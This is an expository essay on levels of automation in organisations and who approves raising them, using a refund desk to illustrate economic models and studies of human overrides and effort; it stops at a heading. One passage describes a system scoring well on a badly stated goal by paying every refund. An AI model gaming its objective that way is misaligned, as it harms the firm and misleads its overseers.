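# Who Decides to Raise the Level of Automation in an Organisation, and Who Answers for It

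## Levels of automation and the right to raise them

The level of automation of a decision is how much of it a system does without a person, from gathering information to acting. Organisations usually raise it in stages. The system first advises a member of staff, then acts once someone approves, and later acts alone. Along the way, somebody loses a power they used to hold. Engineers have classified these stages since the 1970s. Economists have studied who in a firm should decide and who should check, mostly without reference to machines. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have made the two subjects hard to separate, because a firm can now change who decides by changing a setting.

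Imagine a retailer whose refund desk receives 10,000 requests a month. A clerk reads each message, looks up the order and the customer's earlier returns, and pays or refuses. The retailer loses money if she pays when she shouldn't, and may lose a customer if she wrongly refuses. The retailer then buys an AI system from a supplier. At first the system reads the message and the records and recommends a decision, but the clerk still decides and makes the payment herself. Some months later the system prepares the payment and the reply, and the clerk presses a button to send both. Later still, the retailer removes the button, and the system pays or refuses, writes to the customer, and leaves the clerk a record of what it did.

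An organisation could use the same software, with the same model and accuracy, at each of these stages.

### Three scales

The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten levels. The table sets the refund desk alongside the version that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard.

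| Level | What the computer does | On the refund desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk reads, decides and pays |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists payment, part payment, exchange and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only payment and exchange |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends payment, and the clerk pays |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The payment leaves when the clerk presses the button |
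| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment leaves at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clerk receives a notice of every payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The clerk can look a payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The clerk hears of payments that the system flags |
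| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nobody at the desk sees or stops a payment |

The retailer's three stages sit at level 4, level 5 and level 7 or above. It skipped the step from level 5 to level 6, which reverses the effect of not responding. If a clerk goes to lunch, every payment in her queue waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in what the person finds out after the system has acted.

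A single ladder works poorly when a firm automates the parts of a decision unevenly. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The refund system might automate acquisition and analysis heavily, fetching every record and computing the odds that a claim is false, while the clerk still chooses the outcome and types in the payment. A crude rule that refunds every claim made within fourteen days, by contrast, involves almost no analysis but fully automatic action. The refund desk therefore has four levels of automation, and a firm that reports only one has probably chosen the one that makes it look best.

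Automating the first two functions can do harm even though a person still makes the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a clerk who used to read the customer's letter now reads a fraud score. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a study of supply chains, goes further and counts interpreting and ranking information as a form of delegated authority in itself.

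The newest of the three scales starts from the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user. Their examples concern a research assistant, but the roles carry over to the refund desk with the clerk as user:

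- **Operator.** The clerk runs the case and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft.
- **Collaborator.** The clerk and the agent share the work out between them. The agent checks the courier's records while the clerk talks to the customer, and she can take over any part of its work at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent runs the case and asks the clerk for her judgement. She can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
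- **Approver.** The agent turns to the clerk only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, or for a consequential action. She can list in advance the actions that need her approval.
- **Observer.** The clerk can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The labels can mislead. A clerk who must approve every payment is nearer to an operator on this scale, not an "approver", because Feng and colleagues place an agent that executes nothing without the user's consent at the bottom level. Their approver sees only the exceptions, which is why the role is fourth out of five, while Sheridan and Verplank put approval in the middle of their ladder. Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists a scale by Morris and colleagues that names its levels after the role of the AI. The AI is a consultant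 at level 2 on that scale, whereas Feng and colleagues make the user a consultant at level 3. The term "level 3 autonomy" in a contract or policy therefore means very little unless the document names the scale.

The word "user" also causes difficulty. Feng and colleagues use it to mean whoever issues the initial request, which suits one person directing one agent. On the refund desk, the customer sends the request, the clerk approves it, and a manager they may never meet has chosen the settings. The scale describes the clerk's position well but has no place for the manager, who is the one who can change the clerk's position.

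Trumpler and colleagues object to discrete levels in general because assigning one takes subjective judgement and the label cannot reflect how a system changes over its life. Evidence in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supports at least the second objection. The index documents 30 widely used agents, based on public information and correspondence with developers, and 13 of them are tools for automating business workflows. A customer setting up one of these business agents works as an operator or collaborator, but once deployed, the same agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to a class of decisions at a particular time than to a product.

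### What counts as a raise

A raise is a change that moves a class of decisions to a higher level of automation. On the refund desk, the retailer can do this in three ways. It can remove an approval, so that payments no longer wait for the clerk to press a button. It can remove an override, which is a person's power to reject or change the system's decision, so that a clerk who could cancel a payment until five o'clock no longer can. Or it can widen the range of cases the system handles alone, for example from lost parcels to damaged goods as well.

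Widening is the easiest form to miss. Suppose a system handles lost parcels without a clerk's approval, and these account for 2,000 of the 10,000 requests. Adding damaged goods, which account for another 3,000, raises the share that no clerk approves from a fifth to a half, but a register that lists each system by its highest level would not change. The kind of case matters as well as the number. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) proposes a ladder for businesses that climbs from observing, through drafting and preparing actions for approval, to two levels of execution. The lower level covers reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget, and the higher covers high-impact workflows, for which the enterprise must explicitly accept the risk. A refund system that used to issue only store credits by itself and now also makes bank transfers may have moved to the higher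 level, because transfers are not as easy to cancel.

An organisation can weaken an override without removing it. If a desk cuts the veto period from a day to ten minutes, it stays at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, but the clerk loses most of her chance to veto a decision. The organisation should treat such a change the same way as removing the override.

Switching to a better model does not in itself raise the level of automation. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what an agent can do and what it may do on two separate five-level scales. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still have to ask first. An agent's capability limits how much permission it can have. Within that limit, the firm chooses the level according to the possible damage, whether it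 can undo the action, and who would answer for it. The firm can also lower the permitted level again without reassessing what the agent can do. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses to stay in the lower three permission levels. At the third, agents carry out workflows under human supervision.

Keeping the two apart guards against the common mistake of concluding that a system should act alone because it is now good enough. Even if it is good enough, letting it act alone needs a separate defence. In a simulated supply chain, Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and costs. More autonomy helped companies further up the chain and hurt those nearer the customer. One simulation is not enough to base policy on, but the result fits the view that raising the level of automation changes the arrangement rather than simply improving it.

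### Decision rights and the four steps of a decision

A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision and have it carried out. The refund desk involves at least two. The clerk has the right to decide a refund, and someone else has the right to decide whether clerks keep making those decisions.

To see what a raise does to these rights it helps to take a decision apart. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why organisations survive when the people who make important decisions do not bear much of the financial result. They divided the decision process into four steps. Initiation is the generation of proposals. Ratification is the choice of which proposals to carry out. Implementation is the execution of ratified decisions. Monitoring is the measurement of how well the deciders perform, together with the rewards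 that follow from it. Here is how a single refund passes through them at each stage of the retailer's progress:

| Step | Advice | Action with approval | Action alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiation | System recommends | System recommends | System selects |
| Ratification | Clerk | Clerk | Nobody, for the single case |
| Implementation | Clerk pays | System pays | System pays |
| Monitoring | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |

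Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". They claim that organisations of this kind separate the two, so that no individual has exclusive management and control rights over the same decision. They cite an auditing rule that the person who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments. Likewise, whoever approves refunds at the refund desk should not also check the refund account at the end of the month.

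By that standard, action with approval divides the work well, because the system manages and people control. Under action alone, nobody ratifies individual cases, so monitoring is the only control left over them. A manager did approve the rule under which the system now pays, but she did so once, for thousands of refunds that she will never see. If the retailer then lets the same system choose which cases the supervisor reviews, the monitoring is no longer independent either.

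Fama and Jensen did not think that managing decisions should always be separated from controlling them. Where one or a few people hold the relevant knowledge, it can be efficient for them to do both, provided that they also bear the results. A shopkeeper who handles her own refunds performs all four steps and loses her own money when she is wrong. An automated refund system holds the records and can apply them faster than anyone, but it owns no share of the shop and loses nothing by a bad refund. Some person or company outside the system therefore has to supply the safeguard that the shopkeeper's own stake provides.

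The theory also concerns people with interests of their own, so it fits software only loosely. A refund system, for example, does not keep the money for itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, traces part of the corresponding problem to badly stated objectives. A system can score well on the measure its designers chose while defeating their purpose. If the retailer rewards its system for closing requests quickly, the system can score well by paying every refund, including those it should refuse.

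Raising the level of automation involves the same four steps as a refund. An operations manager or the supplier proposes removing the clerk's button, somebody ratifies the proposal, an engineer changes the setting, and somebody later checks whether it was a good idea. A firm may carefully separate these steps for each refund but leave all four to one manager when it raises the level of automation, even though that decision affects every later refund.

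### Authority, trust and accountability

Formal authority is the right to decide as written in rules, contracts or job descriptions. Real authority is effective control over what happens, and it often lies with whoever has the information. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built an economic model of this difference in 1997. A clerk whose job description gives her the last word on every refund, but who has a few seconds for each and confirms whatever the screen recommends, has formal authority but not real authority. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems of the approver's role. Because of it, the level of automation can rise in practice before anyone formally decides to raise it.

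People often say "trust" when they mean reliance or delegation. Trust is a belief that a system will perform well when one depends on it. Reliance is observable use of its output in a particular case. Delegation is the transfer of the decision itself, so that the system acts without approval. A clerk trusts the system when she expects its recommendations to be right more often than her own. She relies on it when she pays a claim because it recommended payment, whatever she privately thinks of it. Her manager delegates when he removes the need for her approval, and he may do that with little trust in the system because the queue has grown too long. Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing a task into parts. They want the trust behind it to match what the system can do.

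When something goes wrong, accountability, liability and blame can also fall on different parties. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. Blame is other people's judgement that someone was at fault, and it can fall on a person who has neither duty. Suppose the system wrongly refuses every claim from one postal district for a month. The operations manager is accountable, so she has to explain this to the board and loses her bonus. The retailer is liable, so it must pay the customers what it owes them, while the clerk who answers the telephone gets the blame.

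The sources disagree about how raising the level of automation affects accountability. Tomašev and colleagues include a transfer of accountability in their definition of delegation, and allow the party that receives the task to be an AI. Zheng and colleagues leave accountability with the organisation even at their highest level, and hold that no agent should operate above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. The second position fits the definition just given more easily, because a refund system can produce an explanation but cannot lose a bonus. In the ExxonMobil scheme, the kind of failure that someone must answer for changes with the level. While the system advises, the failure is bad advice that a person followed. When the system acts under supervision, the failure is an unwanted action. Once nobody supervises the steps, it is more often a fault in the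 goals and limits that people set beforehand, and at the top level it is a fault in the policy that gave the system its authority. As the level rises, questions about a failure therefore go less to the clerk and more to whoever approved the raise.

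## When a firm gains by giving a system the last word

A retailer that removes the clerk's approval gains speed but loses whatever the clerk would have contributed. Her contribution depends partly on whether she has the last word, because she has less reason to look into a case if she expects the system to settle it anyway. Economists studied this problem well before firms could hand decisions to AI systems. Their models show that a firm can lose by giving the last word to the better decider, or even by buying a better system.

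### Authority as a reason to find things out

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects. Some would be disastrous, and at first neither person knows which. Each can put effort into finding out, and learns either everything or nothing. Their interests only partly overlap, since the subordinate may prefer a project that helps his career or takes less work. If the boss holds formal authority and has learned everything, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate has, he gains real authority without formal authority, because she approves whatever he proposes rather than make a blind choice that could be much worse.

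Now suppose the boss also gives her subordinate the formal authority. She can no longer overrule him when both of them are informed, so his research pays off more often and he does more of it. In return, she has to accept his favourite project in place of hers. A boss who already knows the subject very well should therefore keep the decision, since her subordinate's research would add little. A boss with too much to do gets some of the benefit without delegating, because she investigates less, so her subordinate expects fewer interventions and works harder.

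In a halfway arrangement, the subordinate acts without prior approval. The boss can stop him afterwards, but at some loss, so she steps in only when the stakes are high. A refund desk where the system pays at once and a supervisor can claw back large payments works similarly.

Aghion and Tirole give a second reason to delegate, unrelated to effort. Some decisions matter a great deal to the employee and very little to the firm. Leaving them to her makes the job more attractive, so the firm can pay less or take back authority over something else. By this logic, a system that assigns clerks' shifts could cost the retailer more in wages and resignations than it saves in planning time.

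### Replacing the boss's research with a system

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, keep most of this model but replace the boss's research with an AI system. With probability E, the system's reliability, it finds the value of every option at no extra cost and picks the best one for the firm. The employee finds these values with probability e, which represents her effort, and each further bit of effort costs her more than the last.

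The refund desk can pay, part-pay, exchange or refuse. The firm gets B when its favourite option goes through, and the clerk gets a private benefit b when hers does, perhaps because it ends the call pleasantly. The firm gets only αB when the clerk's favourite goes through, and the clerk gets only βb when the firm's does. The congruence parameters α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how well their interests match. When neither the clerk nor the system has found the answer, the desk sends a holding reply, which is worth nothing to anyone.

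The firm first decides who has the last word, and the clerk then chooses her effort. Whichever side lacks the last word reports what it has found, and the other side decides. This gives four possible situations, with the following payoffs to the firm:

| Who has found the answer | Probability | Clerk has the last word | System has the last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | eE | αB | B |
| Only the clerk | e(1 − E) | αB | αB |
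| Only the system | (1 − e)E | B | B |
| Neither | (1 − e)(1 − E) | 0 | 0 |

The clerk still has a job when the system has the last word. The system settles the cases it can and takes her recommendation on the others. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the firm's expected payoff:

- Clerk has the last word: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- System has the last word: EB + (1 − E)eαB

The two columns of the table differ only in the first row, where the clerk and the system both have the answer but would make different choices. So for any fixed amount of effort, the firm gains eE(1 − α)B by giving the system the last word. The only reason to leave it with the clerk is that she works harder when she has it.

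In the model, she works harder when she has the last word. If she then finds the answer, she gets b. If she doesn't, the system supplies its own choice, worth βb to her, with probability E, so her gain from finding the answer is b(1 − Eβ). When the system has the last word, her research matters only if the system finds nothing, so her gain is b(1 − E). Since β is at most 1, the first gain is at least as large as the second. Both shrink as E rises, so she puts in less effort as the system improves, whoever has the last word.

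If β equals 1, the clerk is perfectly happy with the firm's choices, so the two gains are the same and authority does not affect her effort. Having the last word motivates an employee most when she would dislike what the system chooses, provided that her own choices still suit the firm.

### A worked example

Let B = b = 1, and let effort e reduce the clerk's payoff by e²/2. Let α = 0.9, so her choices are nearly as good for the firm as its own, and β = 0.5, so the firm's choices are half as good for her as her own. Her effort is then 1 − 0.5E if she has the last word and 1 − E if the system has it.

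| Reliability E | Effort, clerk decides | Firm's payoff, clerk decides | Effort, system decides | Firm's payoff, system decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no system) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.20 | 0.836 |
| 0.875 | 0.56 | 0.889 | 0.13 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.924 | 0.05 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

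At a reliability of 0.5, the firm gets 0.80 with the clerk in charge and 0.725 with the system in charge. The system's authority overtakes the clerk's at 0.875. (The working paper's formula for this special case has the effort ratio upside down, and would put the system in charge at every level of reliability. The figures here come from the general payoffs.)

Without a system the firm gets 0.90, and a system improves on that only if its reliability is above about 0.889. A free system that finds the right answer four times in five therefore makes this firm worse off, whoever has the last word. The entire loss comes from the clerk working less hard. If she kept up the effort she made before the system arrived, a system with a reliability of 0.5 and the last word would bring the firm 0.95.

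In this model, a decent system can be worse than none only if the firm's staff were very good to begin with. The result depends on a clerk so diligent that, left to herself, she always finds the answer. Suppose her private benefit b is 0.6 instead of 1. Without a system the firm now gets 0.54, and a system with a reliability of 0.5 raises that to 0.68 if the clerk decides or 0.635 if the system does. The crossing point stays at exactly 0.875, so the model's conclusion about who should have the last word is fairly robust.

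In the example, some real authority also moves to the system while formal authority stays with the clerk. At a reliability of 0.95, a clerk with the last word finds the answer herself in about 53% of cases and accepts the system's choice in another 45%, so the system in effect decides nearly half of the refunds.

### Why a firm might want a worse system

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who should have the last word and whether the firm wants the best system it can get. Replacement AI is reliable enough to have the last word, and the firm keeps improving it until it no longer needs the employee. Augmentation AI advises an employee who keeps the last word. It suits a firm whose system is fairly weak and whose staff largely share its goals and put in effort that depends little on how good the system is. Here too, the firm wants the best system it can get.

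The other two types are stranger. Unreliable AI has the last word because the staff's interests are far from the firm's, but the firm deliberately keeps its reliability low so that staff keep working on the cases the system can't settle. Antagonistic AI leaves the last word with well-aligned staff whose effort responds strongly to the system. The firm biases the system's recommendations towards options the staff dislike, so they work harder to avoid needing those recommendations.

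The refund desk shows how a firm could gain from antagonism. With a reliability of 0.5 and the clerk in charge, the firm gets 0.80. If half of the system's recommendations were for an option worth 0.8 to the firm and nothing to the clerk, her effort would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, and the firm's payoff would rise to 0.84. The firm gains even though the recommendations are worse, because she uses fewer of them.

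A real firm probably wouldn't degrade its system on purpose, because it would have to explain to a customer why it had done that to the system that handled her refund. In the worked example, the firm's payoff also falls and then recovers as reliability rises, so its best choice is always either the best system available or none. The example therefore supports waiting for a better system rather than using a mediocre one. Alex Moehring, an economist who studies how people use AI predictions, suggested a more attractive option in an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. He and his co-authors found that people overlook how much their own information overlaps with the system's. Developers could therefore train a system to concentrate on what people aren't already looking at. Such a system might predict less accurately on its own but still be a better adviser.

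### When the employee chooses whether to check

In these models the firm decides who has the last word, but in practice an employee can often hand the work to a system and approve the result unread. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice with a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system, or pass it on and check the result. Checking catches some errors but takes effort, and some workers are much better at it than others. The employer values success more than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

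A worker's gain from handing over a type of task is proportional to how often she does it, so she does best by handing over either every task of that type or none. A slight improvement in the system, or a slightly more tiring task, can therefore move her from handing over none to handing over all.

With the numbers Huang and colleagues use for illustration, a better system can then hurt the employer. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to the employer, which also subtracts 30% of her effort from its own payoff. In one case, the worker spends 1.0 of effort on the task and checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. If the system succeeds 65% of the time, she would lose 1.4 through extra failures by handing over, so she does the work herself. If the system succeeds 70% of the time, she would lose only 0.7, so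 she hands over. The employer then loses 1.3 through the extra failures and gets back 0.3 in effort, so the better system leaves it 1.0 worse off.

For this clerk, the harm begins when the system reaches about 68% and ends at about 74%, when the system is nearly as good as she is. A worker who is good at checking may avoid the harm altogether, because she hands over the work and catches enough of the errors. If the employer can observe checking, it can also pay for it directly, which makes checked delegation more common in the model. The clerk gives up her real authority because the effort isn't worth it to her, not because she is lazy or misjudges the system.

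### Automation at the bottom and authority at the top

Automation can also shift decisions between people. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019), in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, use the example of a car company whose executive must decide how far to favour its new electric cars over its established petrol cars. Only the manager of the electric division knows how much the market has changed, and he cares more about his own division's profit than petrol's. In a market that has shifted as far as it can, a decision of 0 would suit petrol perfectly and a decision of 1 would suit electric perfectly. Before any automation, an executive who knew the market had shifted that far would choose 0.5, while a manager who gives petrol's profit half the weight she does would choose 0.67. She can either decide without his information or let him decide and accept his bias.

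In the model, the firm automates low-level tasks such as assembly, and a machine's output doesn't depend on how well the decision suits its division. An executive who keeps the decision therefore automates the electric division, where her ignorance would do the most damage, while one who delegates automates the petrol division to protect it from the manager's bias. As the firm becomes able to automate more, keeping the decision becomes the better choice.

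The manager loses authority even though machines have taken over only the work beneath him. When Dogan and colleagues let him send reports to the executive, automating his division also made those reports less informative than any other use of the machines would have. At the retailer, automating the clerks' work could likewise move refund policy from store managers to head office.

The paper acknowledges that earlier research has linked technology to both more and less centralisation. Its result also depends on automation making work steadier. That is a reasonable assumption for a welding robot, but an AI agent whose results vary from case to case may not make work steadier.

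A firm may not need to reallocate formal authority. In *AI as Strategist*, a thought experiment about AI systems that set a company's strategy, Gans (2025) argues that formal control matters less as the AI becomes more credible. Where there is plenty of data and the system's analysis is clearly good, people follow it anyway. The retailer could then get most of the system's value while leaving the last word with the clerk. The problem of her effort would remain, since she has little reason to investigate when she expects to follow the recommendation.

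### What managers' overrides are worth

In all of these models, the human has some useful knowledge. Data are needed to show whether people make good use of their power to overrule a system. The best-known field evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could ignore it.

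Introducing the test increased new hires' tenure by about 25%. This matters in a business where the median worker left after 99 days and the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Managers kept their discretion throughout, so the gain came from advice alone.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. They compared 445 managers, adjusting for location, local unemployment and the mix of applicants. Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, the opposite of what we would expect if they overruled the test because they had better information. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with job tenures 6–7% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common, with a gain of roughly 9% at locations where the exception rate was one standard deviation above the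 average.

The researchers found no sign that managers' exceptions raised output per hour, which could have made up for shorter stays. They had output figures for about a quarter of the hires. They also looked at higher-rated applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. These workers stayed 12–14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired before them. When greens were passed over for yellows, the difference was only 4% and too imprecise to rely on.

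The study was observational, and its data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely. The jobs were simple, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues point to research on more skilled work where human judgement helps.

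The study suggests that Athey and colleagues' model overestimates the employee's judgement. In the model, she either knows what every option is worth or knows that she doesn't. Hiring managers can be confident and wrong, though the data can't separate those who were mistaken from those who were pursuing their own preferences. Either way, an override is worth less than the model assumes, so a firm would gain by giving the system the last word at a lower level of reliability than the model implies. But no firm in the study made the test binding, so nobody knows how the managers would have behaved without their discretion.

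### Whether effort falls as systems improve

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, is an early and much-quoted test of the prediction that people make less effort as their system gets better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. The applications came from an international survey that had measured that ability, so the recruiters' judgements could be checked. Some recruiters had no AI help. Others had a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy.

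The headline finding was that recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system. Recruiters made the right call about 75.4% of the time with the 75% system, about 74.4% with the 85% system, and 72.3% with no help. The one-point gap between the two systems could easily be chance. The gap was larger on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was only borderline.

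The evidence on effort is firmer, though it fits the theory less well than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters with no system spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% system spent around 10 seconds more, and those with the 85% system spent about as long as those with none. The number of times they clicked to open sections of an application didn't differ reliably. The timings don't match Athey and colleagues' model, in which people work hardest with no system and less with each improvement. Perhaps the 75% system's recommendations were doubtful enough that recruiters stopped to question them.

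Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more damaging objection, that the recruiters relied too little on the better system. It was right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. He also points out that the instructions described the two systems with different words ("very well" and "well") as well as different numbers, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more hopeful about the result on time.

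*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information.

The best policy in their data is to let the system decide the cases where it is confident and to send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction adds almost nothing once the cases are divided this way. An earlier experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had a similar result. Unless people could learn to use the predictions better, the best design usually gave a case to either a human or the AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI help.

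Athey and colleagues' model allows the firm to assign the last word according to what everyone can observe about a case. Suppose half of the refund requests are easy, with a reliability of 0.95, and half are hard, with a reliability of 0.3. In the worked example, the firm averages 0.867 if the clerk decides everything and 0.847 if the system does. If the system has the last word on the easy requests and the clerk on the hard ones, the firm averages 0.881. By the same arithmetic, it would average 0.926 if it also switched the system off for the hard requests so that the clerk worked at full effort. The fact-checking results don't support switching the system off, since the best policy there was to show the prediction in full.

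A drop in effort isn't always a problem. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which reports field experiments on teamwork, suggests that people may be sensibly delegating the tasks AI does well. But a firm has to measure results as well as effort, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. They compared 38 cases from one clinician in a chest X-ray dataset. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time, but the share of cases with every diagnosis right fell from 45% to 39%. The AI alone managed 37%. A hospital that measured only the time saved would have counted this as a success. One clinician's results prove nothing about clinicians in general, and the paper uses the example only to show how to fit its model.

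### Assumptions that change the answer

The most important assumption in Athey and colleagues' model is that when a system finds the answer, it picks exactly what the firm wants. Suppose its choice is worth only 0.9 to the firm, because its designers gave it a slightly wrong target. When both the system and the clerk know the answer, its choice is then exactly as good for the firm as hers, but the firm still loses her effort by giving the system the last word. In the worked example, the reliability at which the firm breaks even rises from 0.875 to 1, so the firm can never gain by giving the system the last word. A refund system that its owner rewards for closing requests quickly could easily have a target that far off.

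The model also assumes that a system that hasn't found the answer gives none and leaves the decision to the clerk. Dell'Acqua's systems gave a recommendation on every application, including the ones they got wrong. If such a system has the last word, the clerk's knowledge goes unused, and cases counted as zero in the model can become losses. A retailer therefore needs to know how often the system gives a wrong answer without indicating uncertainty, as well as how often it is right.

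Finally, authority makes people work harder only if they expect to keep it. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate does his research because the boss can't take the decision back once he is informed, and they are describing rights that a contract or a company's charter protects. A clerk's last word over refunds may depend only on a setting that her manager can change in an afternoon. If she expects the manager to change it next quarter, she has little reason to learn to spot false claims now. How much effort a firm gains by leaving her the last word therefore depends on who can take it away and how easily they can do so.

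## Who approves a raise inside an organisation

The clerk makes the final decision on refunds until somebody approves letting the system make it. The manager who runs the desk, an executive whom the retailer has named as the system's owner, a risk department, or the chief executive and board could plausibly give that approval. A union or a regulator may have a say as well, but the firm first has to choose among its own people. They know different things about the system and gain and lose different things when it starts to act alone.

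### Knowledge against incentives

The usual starting point is *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. They call knowledge general if it is easy to pass on and specific if it is hard. Last month's refund total is general knowledge because a manager can email it. A clerk may sense that a certain kind of photograph of a broken vase usually means a false claim. Her knowledge is specific because she might struggle to put it into words.

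People decide badly when they lack the relevant specific knowledge. An organisation can bring the knowledge to the person who has the right to decide, or move that right to the person who has the knowledge. Moving the right is often cheaper, but the person who receives it has her own interests. As the right moves down from the top of a firm, the cost of poor information falls and the cost of conflicting interests rises. Jensen and Meckling argue that the right belongs at the level where the sum of the two costs is lowest.

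They also explain why firms find this harder than markets do. A shop owner can sell her shop to someone who would run it better, and she gets a lower price if she has run it badly. An employee can't sell her right to approve refunds, so the firm has to assign rights itself and then measure and reward how people use them. If the best-informed manager has poor incentives, the firm can give the right to someone else or change what it rewards her for.

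Approving a raise, unlike approving a refund, requires knowing how often the system makes errors when no clerk corrects it, what those errors cost, and whether the firm can undo them. The clerk knows the unusual cases, the engineer knows the system's limits, and the finance department sees the losses some months later. Whoever approves the raise will therefore rely on other people's reports for at least part of this knowledge.

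### Four possible holders of the right

Some invented figures illustrate the incentives. The operations manager proposes that the system pay damaged-goods claims by itself. There are 3,000 claims a month, and each takes $1 of a clerk's time to approve, so the raise would save $3,000 a month. The system would also pay some false claims that the clerk would have stopped, at $40 each. The retailer therefore gains if there are fewer than 75 such false claims a month.

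In a bad version of the proposal, the system pays 120 extra false claims, which cost $4,800 and leave the retailer $1,800 a month worse off. In a good version, it pays 25, which cost $1,000 and leave the retailer $2,000 a month better off.

| Who ratifies | What counts for them | Bad proposal | Good proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line manager with a staffing budget | The saving | Approves | Approves |
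| Risk function that answers for losses | The false claims | Refuses | Refuses |
| Business owner charged with both | The saving and the false claims | Refuses | Approves |
| Chief executive or board | Both, as others report them | Depends on the report | Depends on the report |

The line manager in the first row sponsors the raise, and the most obvious mistake a firm can make is to let her ratify it too. Her own budget improves by $3,000 a month, while the false claims are charged to a central account, where they are hard to spot among thousands of legitimate refunds. She may honestly believe for years that the raise was a success. Fama and Jensen's separation of initiation from ratification is meant for cases like this.

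Separating the sponsor from the person who ratifies helps only if the ratifier has some information that didn't come from the sponsor. Suppose the manager tells the board to expect 60 extra false claims when the true number is 120. The board will approve a raise that loses $1,800 a month. The board has formal authority, but the manager has the real authority because the board relies on the manager's estimate. Boards and chief executives can't do much about this case by case because they don't have time to study the refund system, let alone every other system in the company. In some regulated industries, senior managers are personally liable for what goes wrong, which makes them more careful but not better informed.

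A risk function can measure the number of false claims itself, because it can test the system without the manager's permission. But its staff gain nothing from faster refunds and may lose their jobs over a scandal, so they have a strong incentive to refuse more automation. The retailer could let the risk function certify the number of false claims and leave the decision to an owner who bears the consequences of both slow refunds and false claims. This seems to me the best available arrangement, though it requires two signatures and someone has to pay for the testing.

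The owner in the table does well because the refund losses come out of her budget. If the retailer names an executive as the system's owner but leaves those losses in the central account, that executive has the same incentives as the line manager.

### The AI Decision Matrix

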